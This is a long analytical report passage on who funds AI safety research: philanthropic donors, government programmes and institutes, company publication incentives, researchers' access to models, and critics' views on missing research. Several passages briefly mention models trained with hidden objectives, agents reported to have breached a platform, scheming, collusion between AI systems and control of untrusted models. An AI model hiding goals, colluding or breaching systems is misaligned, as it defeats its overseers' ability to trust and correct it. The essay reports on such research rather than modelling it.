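The opposing case is that researchers take up problems once progress in AI makes them concrete, and donors then fund work already under way. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. By 2023 it was spending about $46 million a year on AI safety, yet the number of safety preprints had grown by a factor of two and a half. This growth could still be a delayed effect of the earlier funding, since the 2021 total included grants that paid out over several years.

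The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX comes close to an experiment. The FTX Future Fund began making grants in February 2022 and had given an estimated $32 million for AI safety by August, including $6.6 million for Redwood and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The fund closed, and some recipients had to return money.

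Safety preprints more than doubled in 2023, after the field lost FTX's funding. If output had depended closely on that year's donations, it should have slowed, but other changes make the effect of the loss hard to isolate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund raised its grants from $18.1 million to $42.3 million in 2023, an increase equal to about three-quarters of what FTX had given. Researchers who lost grants may also have taken jobs at AI companies and kept publishing. The episode does suggest that the field could survive suddenly losing one donor when public interest in AI was rising fast, though the same loss in 2016 could have been much worse.

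On balance, donors mattered most before a subject had a market or a working system to study. For years they funded work on controlling very capable AI when few others would. Once large language models arrived, most new technical questions came from the models.

### A few donors, and a new name

AI safety research depends more on Open Philanthropy than the number of grant-making funds suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, specialises in small grants, with a median of about $25,000 for AI safety, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. It can support a student whom Open Philanthropy would never have considered, but about 40% of its income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

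Open Philanthropy tried to broaden its donor base. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and divided its work into 13 funds that other donors can join. It directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. It gave away more than $1 billion across all its causes that year, so most of the money probably still came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

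Its spending on AI has since grown very quickly. The latest totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover technical safety, security and field-building:

| Year | Money committed |
| --- | --- |
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | on track for more than $1 billion |

In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. That also exceeds the roughly $339 million in government programmes that the 2026 dataset lists across all years, so the dataset's finding that governments overtook philanthropy around 2023 is at least out of date. Grantees will spend some of the committed money over several years, but one organisation now expects to commit in a single year more than 500 times what Farquhar thought the entire narrow field spent in 2014.

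Having so much money changes the problem a donor faces. In 2016 Karnofsky had few projects ready to fund and wanted to spend staff time finding them. Coefficient Giving is now publicly asking people, through *Project Tailwind* (2026), to found new initiatives on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This is close to a search for undone science, except that the donor does much of the work of identifying the problems, so those its staff overlook may go unfunded unless another funder supports them.

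### Donors with a stake in AI companies

Much AI safety funding now depends on the success of the companies whose products it is meant to make safe. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are heavily exposed to AI. Coefficient Giving also has AI investments, and the Against Malaria Foundation will receive shares from them, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

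Anthropic, which makes Claude, could be the largest new source of money. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. The founders may give to any cause, and many charities outside AI hope to benefit. Two of the seven, Dario Amodei and Olah, were among those who advised Open Philanthropy, the main donor, when it judged MIRI in 2016. They may now become major donors themselves, and the company they co-founded is one of those that safety researchers study.

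*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next wave of donations, which it puts at $40 billion a year, to two stock market listings. That amount is about 40 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, so the field seems unlikely to absorb more than a small part of it soon.

A donor who owns shares in an AI company has a reason to prefer research that makes its products more reliable over research that might show they should not be sold. The same donor loses money if a campaign for strict regulation succeeds. The donor need not be dishonest, since people who became rich by building AI often sincerely believe that it should be built. A researcher who hopes for the donor's support can guess these preferences without being told, and may choose a question the donor is more likely to fund.

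There is some evidence against the suspicion that donors only want to protect the industry. Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and, as Stan reports, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to breach the AI platform Hugging Face. A donor with only that aim would be unlikely to fund an organisation that does such work. An investigation of a company in which the donor holds a large stake would be a harder test.

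Shares in AI companies also have an advantage as a source of money for safety research. Their value should rise if AI advances quickly, which is when the research is most needed. If progress stalls, the shares provide less money, but the research is also less urgent. One commenter on Chen's questions made this point about a possible crash in which the leading AI companies lose 80% of their value within two years. Another reported getting a 10% estimate from Claude for the chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher.

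The argument works only if AI companies' share prices rise and fall with the danger from AI. Those prices might fall because of a recession, a price war or a lost lawsuit while the models kept improving. Safety groups would then lose their income while they still had just as much work to do, as FTX's grantees did in November 2022.

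## What governments and companies funded after 2015

In October 2016, less than two years after the open letter on AI, the US government published a research plan that included a passage on machines that rewrite themselves. Agencies that had shown little interest in AI safety in the narrow sense soon funded closely related work, usually described to suit their own missions. Companies also came to do much of the research, and they control the models, computers and data that outsiders need to study the most capable systems.

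### The same problems in the agencies' words

NITRD, the programme that had counted federal spending on dependable software, produced the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* in 2016. The fourth of its seven strategies was safety and security. Much of this was familiar engineering, such as verification and defence against attacks, but the plan also covered "recursive self-improvement", in which a program makes substantial changes to its own software. It called for research on checking that such systems keep to their designers' goals, on confining them during evaluation, and on getting them to infer what their users value. MIRI had worked on self-modifying programs for years, and in 2000 Ng and Russell had published on inferring goals.

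Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, by the plan's estimate. That is more than 300 times the $3.28 million that Sebastian Farquhar found was spent on the whole narrow field that year. The plan set priorities but gave no agency any money, so it shows only that officials had accepted the subject.

DARPA funded related work through its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017. One team, at Oregon State University, received $6.5 million over four years, nearly as much as the Future of Life Institute's 37 grants combined. DARPA had in mind a soldier or intelligence analyst deciding whether to trust a neural network's recommendation, whereas a safety researcher might want to look inside the network to see whether it has a goal its makers did not intend.

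DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme dealt with vehicles and other machines whose software learns. Engineers normally certify a controller before anyone uses it, but a learning system may change afterwards or meet situations unlike its training. The agency wanted mathematical guarantees at the design stage and monitors that keep checking the machine while it runs. In 2018 it announced a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programmes, with robustness and explanation among the aims.

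The NSF came closest to funding the narrow field in 2023, with a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which Open Philanthropy partly funded. The NSF described the problem as building learning systems that people can safely rely on where failures cause harm, so applicants did not need to mention superintelligence. But it ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly by improving ordinary performance. This mattered a lot to people in the narrow field, who did not want safety money to pay for more capable AI. Even so, $20 million is only about 2% of what the NSF's computing directorate spent in 2014.

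People who blame the funders for the earlier gap can point out that little had to change. DARPA already allowed one manager to start a programme, and the NSF already issued calls on chosen subjects. If a few changes of wording were enough in 2016, they might also have been enough in 2005.

This argument is not very convincing for explainable AI. Neural networks that were both widely useful and too complicated to understand became common only after about 2012, so DARPA acted within a few years of the problem appearing. The argument works better for the off-switch problem, which could be studied without a working system, but neither DARPA programme took it up even after 2015. The agencies mostly moved into the parts of AI safety that new technology had made useful to them. Their earlier inaction therefore looks partly like a sensible wait for working systems and partly like indifference to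 theory without an application, as one would expect from their procedures.

### Institutes inside government

In 2023, governments also began to employ safety researchers themselves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no power to regulate. They mainly evaluate models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Some other governments gave similar work to bodies with different powers, such as the EU's AI Office, which is a regulator.

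The sums in 2024 were modest and covered different periods:

| Body | Funding reported in 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/2025 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set it up, in 2022 |

In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the British institute's testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). This increase alone is larger than the institute's original budget.

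The British and American governments have both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The British institute continued to support work on the narrow field's questions after its name changed. In July 2025 it and its partners opened the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control and acting as its developers intend.

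Araujo and colleagues report a criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, could affect their impartiality. The institutes also depend on companies for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the British institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of the model's safeguards worked. The institute's staff had the skill to run the tests, but OpenAI had no obligation to act on the results.

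Companies also contribute to public research in kind. The Treasury's package includes £165 million for biosecurity, £100 million of it for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give that laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which could be twice its public funding. Credits are useful for studying pathogens, but they don't let researchers see how the models work.

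### What companies study and what they avoid

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They looked for technical work on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse and found 80 papers, each of which they assigned to the topic it fitted best. They then asked how research on each topic would affect a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products:

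| Topic | Papers | Main effect on the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Makes products more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts skilled staff and may lead to better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Opens up high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Helps to satisfy regulators |
| Power-seeking | 3 | May limit what a product can do |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes products more reliable |
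| Safety by design | 2 | Offers only a distant and uncertain return |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with regulation and privacy law |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Risks bad publicity and legal liability |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Brings little credit, since blame for failures is unclear |
| Control of untrusted AI | 0 | Allows use of models that may be misaligned |

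The four most popular topics account for 69 of the 80 papers (86%), and all four have an obvious commercial use. Making a system more robust, for instance, may slightly reduce its best performance, but a hospital or carmaker will want a product that copes with unusual cases.

Delaney and colleagues expected incentives to keep discouraging research on three topics. One was deliberately building small models with a dangerous trait, much as biologists study a disease in mice. A company that does this may produce evidence for stricter regulation, and it may be harder to defend in court because it can no longer claim it did not know about the danger.

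Another area was the safety of many AI systems acting together. If trading programs from several developers cause a crash, nobody may know whom to blame, so no single developer has much reason to prevent it. The third was safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe than deep learning. A company that has spent billions on deep learning has little reason to look for a replacement.

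Public money has gone to making AI safe by design. In 2024, ARIA, a British research agency modelled on DARPA, was putting £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to build AI systems with mathematical proofs that the risk stays below a set limit. Ideally, public funding would complement company research in this way. The programme also revived the older verification tradition and applied it to very capable AI.

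The count of papers leaves out unpublished work, and companies have good reasons not to publish some of it, since a paper on resisting attacks may help attackers. The count also understates DeepMind's research on interactions between AI systems, which mostly fell outside the search. Incentives alone do not determine what companies research, because employees may care about safety for its own sake.

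Anthropic, for example, continued to build deliberately misaligned models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Companies have also taken more interest in control, as Delaney and colleagues expected. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an outside assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR is a non-profit evaluation group that began as ARC Evals.

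### Before and after release

Delaney and colleagues considered only research on developing safe systems, but Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, also looked at what happens once people use them. They took 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors.

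Companies increasingly focused their research on the stages before release, especially training models to behave as intended and testing them. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. By this count, the universities produced 3,578 papers on generative AI and the companies produced 1,527, but the companies' papers received about 50% more citations.

A keyword search found few papers on the riskiest uses and effects of released products, such as medical advice, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They made up 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. Only six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with topics such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction to chatbots or romantic attachment to them.

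Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. If they are right about the second cause, the narrow field's success helped create a new gap. But their data cannot separate the two causes, and the universities' 6% counts against the commercial explanation, because universities have no chatbot to protect from bad publicity, yet they studied these subjects barely more than companies did.

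The individual topics fit the commercial explanation better. Companies wrote almost as many papers as universities on accuracy, which customers want (24 versus 28), but far fewer on misinformation (8 versus 53). The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it will have missed papers that used other words.

One of these gaps has since narrowed. Companies had mostly not studied how conversational AI persuades people, but the AI Security Institute, a government body, ran large-scale experiments on the subject and published them in *Science*. Such experiments can show how chatbots could change people's opinions, but researchers would need the companies' records to find out whether and how this is happening to actual users.

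### What outsiders cannot see

Strauss and colleagues list several kinds of data that only the companies have: conversation logs, safety incident reports, the datasets used to adjust a model's behaviour, and internal test results. A university researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier can interview volunteers, but she cannot see how millions of conversations developed over a year, which makes the study nearly impossible for her. The company could do the study with data it already holds. If campaigners have called for the study and the company has not done it, it counts as undone science.

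Access to the model matters as well. Someone who can only send it questions sees just its answers, but someone with its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also examine how it produces those answers or retrain it. In the study by Marks and colleagues, the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden aim, while the fourth could only question the model and failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but outside researchers studying a commercial model can usually only question it too.

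Training a leading model is also far too expensive for an ordinary research grant, since the computation already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2024. Academics can work on smaller models with public weights, and Delaney and colleagues note that this suits interpretability quite well. The risk, which Hibbard saw in 2014, is that methods developed on simple systems will fail on more capable ones.

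A company can solve the access problem by giving a trusted outsider access, but then everyone else has to rely on that outsider's judgement. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR internal data so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

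According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they depended on redacted material. But it warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have favoured a different one could not argue for it.

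The access was still valuable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Secrecy also varies with the subject. In METR's assessment of four companies earlier that year, redactions mostly did not affect the conclusions. Information about how fast a company does research, and how it achieves that speed, is more valuable to its rivals.

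A British House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, repeating that the information could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

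Anthropic's reason concerns safety as well as profit, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could accelerate a dangerous race. This is a good reason not to publish, but a weaker one for refusing to share a confidential copy, unless the company expects the committee to leak it. Byrne wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

Strauss and colleagues suggest several levels of access. Academics would get limited samples of data with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would receive some legal protection in return, since people suing them can use the same records.

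### Who should give up computing power

Inside a company, safety researchers compete for computing power with colleagues who make models more capable and with paying customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether capability research or customers should give up some computing power. Gan models one company over 18 months, starting when AI can automate coding and ending when it outperforms top experts. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the computing power, customers 45% and safety research 5%.

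The danger in the model has two parts. One builds up for every month the company spends with a dangerous system, and the other comes from each step to a more capable one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both. If H is the total danger over the period, the probability of catastrophe is:

- P = 1 − e^(−H)

The main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to H ≈ 1.39. If safety knowledge halved the danger throughout, H would fall to 0.69 and the probability of catastrophe to 50%.

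If customers give up computing power, they get worse service for a while but new models arrive on time. If capability research gives it up, progress slows, which leaves more time for safety research but also prolongs exposure to the systems that already exist. Customers lose in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will release when it finishes. Gan compares how much danger each choice removes per unit of service that customers lose:

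| When capability research finishes | Customers give up computing | Capability research gives it up | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers can use all the computing it releases | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

The answer changes when customers can use 63.5% of all computing power after the period ends. In the main example, customers may lose services equal to about two months of the period's average. This allows the safety share to rise from 5% to 14.8%, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety computing early reduces it further, to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later.

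Capability research should pay in any case if it already takes more than about 64% of the computing power. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that its share might be that high. At most 27% of spending on computing went to serving paying customers, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. But that remainder includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

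These percentages follow from assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much danger a unit of safety research removes. The threshold depends heavily on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. It ranged from 36.5% to 239.9% under the assumptions Gan tried in one comparison, and any figure above 100% means capability research should always pay. The model does not include rival companies' responses and represents rivals only by a rule that no advance may come more than 12 months late.

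A regulator applying such a rule would need to know how much computing power already goes to safety. Anthropic has estimated that safety work uses about 6% of its research computing, based on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. Labels are hard to check because some safety work also makes models more capable, as training on human feedback did. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent auditors but sets no minimum for safety computing. OpenAI set its own minimum in 2023, when it promised that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible for that research in 2024.

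## Which questions remain undone, and who says so

Safety researchers, their critics and AI companies disagree about what research is missing. Critics of AI safety's donors accuse them of the same fault the donors once found in public agencies. They say the donors paid a small, closed community to study speculative disasters and drew attention away from people AI already harms. There is fairly good evidence that the community is closed, but much less that it took money or researchers from other subjects.

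### A closed community

The main study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton. They began in 2022 by looking at whom the FTX Future Fund was paying, then examined four activities through which the AI safety community spreads its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, the study of a group by observing what its members do and say.

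Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who encounters the same ideas at each stage as she reads *Superintelligence* in a campus club, finds the community's forums, chooses a career based on what she reads there, and ends up building language models at a company.

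In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that research posted on forums spreads quickly without peer review. In a discussion in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she recalled a philosopher asking whether safety researchers declare their funding as researchers paid by the tobacco industry do. Ahmed said she had instead seen forum users advising each other to play down links to effective altruism. Some professors had used Future Fund money to buy time off from teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant.

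People inside the field say similar things. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers and funders who live in a few cities, hire from one another's organisations and often share houses. Language researchers told the magazine that newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor.

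A closed community has advantages. People who know each other can skip a lot of vetting, while even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a long time in AI. But members who share the same fears may see what they expect. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims, with studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which confirmation bias misled capable scientists.

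### What the critics want studied

Gebru and Torres (2024) make the harshest criticism, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who worked on AI safety before turning against it. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of overlapping beliefs about how technology could transform humanity. They trace the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as people at nearly everything, to these beliefs, and the beliefs to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, AI companies talk about safety to avoid accountability for harm. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI, because engineers can write safety procedures for such systems.

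An idea's origin does not show whether it is true. A machine could escape human control even if the first people to worry about it had objectionable views. But the origin may explain which questions a community forgets to ask. Torres told Hendrix that the literature contains almost nothing about what the future should look like to, for example, indigenous or disabled people.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a milder case in the journal *Science*. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) observed that companies were said to be investing heavily in safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. It called for "sociotechnical" research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. A technical researcher might measure how often a model writes a convincing scam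 letter, while a sociotechnical one would also ask how banks stop scams and which customers lose their savings. Lazar and Nelson wanted to broaden safety research rather than reduce it, because they thought future dangers needed this approach as much as present ones.

Others object to who gets consulted. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), AI companies design their published safety frameworks internally, without democratic debate or consultation with affected communities. A summary of a 2023 workshop by Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society similarly noted that community advocacy groups were missing from much safety work. In one respect, these complaints fit the idea of undone science better than the early demands for AI safety did, because a person arrested because of a faulty face recognition match can speak for herself, as the residents of Norco could.

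### Did safety research take anything away?

Critics mainly argue that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from addressing present harms. But a donor who stops funding one subject will not necessarily fund the one a critic prefers. If Dustin Moskovitz had never funded AI safety, his money might well have gone to fighting malaria or improving farm animal welfare, which effective altruists also favour, rather than to research on biased algorithms.

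Other foundations have since put new money into the subjects the critics raised. In October 2025 ten of them, including the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, launched Humanity AI, a coalition that pledged $500 million over five years. It covers AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security. The pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. Safety funding evidently did not stop other donors from giving, but it is still much larger.

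The charge is harder to dismiss when it concerns politicians' attention, because foundations can't give legislators more time. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the Ahmed and Gebru papers, told Hendrix that groups linked to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Ahmed argued that politicians who discuss speculative risks have less time for problems whose solutions they could test now. Her study cannot show how much time they lost, because she and her colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth.

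AI ethics, the study of bias, unfairness and other harms from systems in use, has not disappeared. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. The counts make it hard to argue that universities abandoned the subject, though they cannot show how many ethics papers there would have been without the safety funding.

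Universities are also taking up safety research, which should make the field less closed. Transformer reports that most academics considered it fringe until quite recently, but Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls it a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. But the usual donors pay for MATS, and academics may follow the donors' interests too. Saphra and a co-author joked in 2024 that people took up interpretability because students needed advisers, funders needed grant recipients, and there was free pizza.

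### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 102,329 conference papers and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords.
2. A language model removed the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.
3. They classed each author as "pure safety" if all the keywords in that person's papers came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if all came from the ethics list, and "mixed" otherwise.
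4. They connected everyone who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with only one paper.

They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) were classed as mixed, so the 83.1% figure describes a divide between two groups that together make up less than half of the regular authors. The keywords may overstate the number of mixed authors, since a safety researcher who mentions fairness once is counted as mixed.

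Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the two. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration comes from a few very prolific authors, which most fields have. Another of their measures is better evidence of a real but moderate divide. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

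AI ethics and AI safety overlap more in their subjects than their co-authorships suggest. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks. Both fields often studied seven kinds of risk, including models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, missing governance and malicious use. The wording of safety papers has also become more similar to that of ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

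Some risks appeared almost entirely in either the ethics papers or the safety papers. Ethics researchers studied people who cannot appeal automated decisions, software that manages workers, and the unequal effects of AI on the environment. Safety researchers studied programs that improve themselves, secret cooperation between AI systems, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Most of the safety papers came from the websites of chosen organisations and researchers, so choosing others could have changed the list.

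A broad enough definition of AI safety would remove the boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Research on biased hiring software would then qualify. They point out that many safety researchers and organisations do not talk about their field this way.

### Three lists of missing research

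Jeff Howard's done and undone pairs from the chlorine dispute can show where these groups disagree. None of them has published such a list, so the entries below are inferred from their research, complaints and incentives:

| Who is complaining | Research they see getting done | Matching research they see left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety researchers | Training models to give answers that people like | Finding out what a model would do if it could deceive those people |
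| Safety researchers | Tests for dangers that somebody has already thought of | A search for dangerous abilities that nobody expected |
| Ethics researchers | Explaining a model's workings to engineers | Explaining a decision to the person it affects, who may want to appeal |
| Ethics researchers | Making general-purpose models safer | Building systems for one defined task |
| Companies | New ways to make a model misbehave | Defences that do not make the product slower or less helpful |
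| Companies | Estimates of the harm a model could do | Estimates of the good that people lose when a company withholds it |

Some of these demands are compatible. Roytburg and Miller suggest that interpretability methods from safety research could help with the bias audits that ethics researchers want. An engineer and a refused loan applicant need different explanations, but both explanations require someone to know why the model gave its answer.

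People disagree much more deeply about general-purpose models, which companies sell and most safety researchers now study. If Gebru and Torres are right that nobody should build such systems, making them safer mainly helps companies sell something that should not exist. Howard saw the same problem in calls for more tests on individual chlorinated chemicals. A safety researcher can answer that companies will build general-purpose models whether or not she works on them, and that refusing to help would leave more than a billion users with less safe products.

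Monitoring is a more practical source of conflict. Safety researchers want tools that record and check what AI agents do. But when an agent handles someone's email and calendar, a complete record of its actions also reveals a great deal about that person. Ethics researchers have long studied data collection without consent, and they would want to know who can read these records before anyone builds the tools.

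### What experts would pay for

A survey of specialists gives a more systematic list, at least for technical work. For O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, 53 of 515 invited researchers rated parts of a list of 105 research areas. Respondents gave each area two scores from 1 to 5:

- importance: would solving its main problems significantly reduce the risk that AI kills more than 100 people or does more than $10 billion of damage?
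- tractability: would another $10 million over two years bring significant, measurable progress?

Multiplying the two average scores gives an area's "promise". Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, with 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. Six of the ten most promising areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Other areas seemed important but too hard for $10 million:

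| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Importance ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting new abilities | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 | 3.00 | 7 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |

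The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5, its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have ranked sixth. The respondents also chose which areas to rate, so probably many were judging their own subject.

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous abilities get too little money for their importance. The ratings alone cannot show this, because respondents judged what extra money would achieve, not how much each area already received. But five of the 31 respondents who prioritised such tests gave the conclusion some direct support, writing that the main obstacle was a lack of money for skilled staff.

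The definition of importance also favours the narrow field's concerns. A wrongful arrest causes no deaths and costs far less than $10 billion, so even a complete solution to faulty face recognition might score low. O'Brien and colleagues included fairness and privacy on their list but deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical research. Even so, "Manage conflicts between different values", which is close to ethics researchers' concerns, ranked tenth.

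The areas with high importance and low tractability probably need government involvement, as O'Brien and colleagues argue. Much of the work is security engineering, which takes large teams several years. A donor who gives many small grants could fund excellent papers on controlling access to models without making any model harder to steal.

### Research that people want stopped

Part of the safety movement regards some research, chiefly work towards superintelligence, as negative knowledge, too dangerous to pursue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expects that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The campaign group PauseAI protests against AI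 development, and its American founder spoke at a 2026 demonstration called Stop the AI Race, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

Gebru and Torres, who reject most of the movement's beliefs, also want researchers to stop trying to build AGI. The two sides would therefore end much of the same research, for different reasons. They might disagree about how long the ban should last, because Gebru and Torres would give up the goal of AGI, while even the most alarmed safety advocates, according to Torres, want it eventually, once it is safe.

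Joanna Kempner's interviews, published in 2010, show that scientists usually avoid forbidden research because of informal limits. Research towards superintelligence is different. It has loud opponents, but companies pay very well for it and announce it proudly, so scientists who do it have little reason to keep quiet among colleagues. Its opponents have not made it taboo within the profession, which is one reason they are asking for a law. People can debate and repeal a law, unlike the unwritten rules that Kempner's scientists had no way to appeal.

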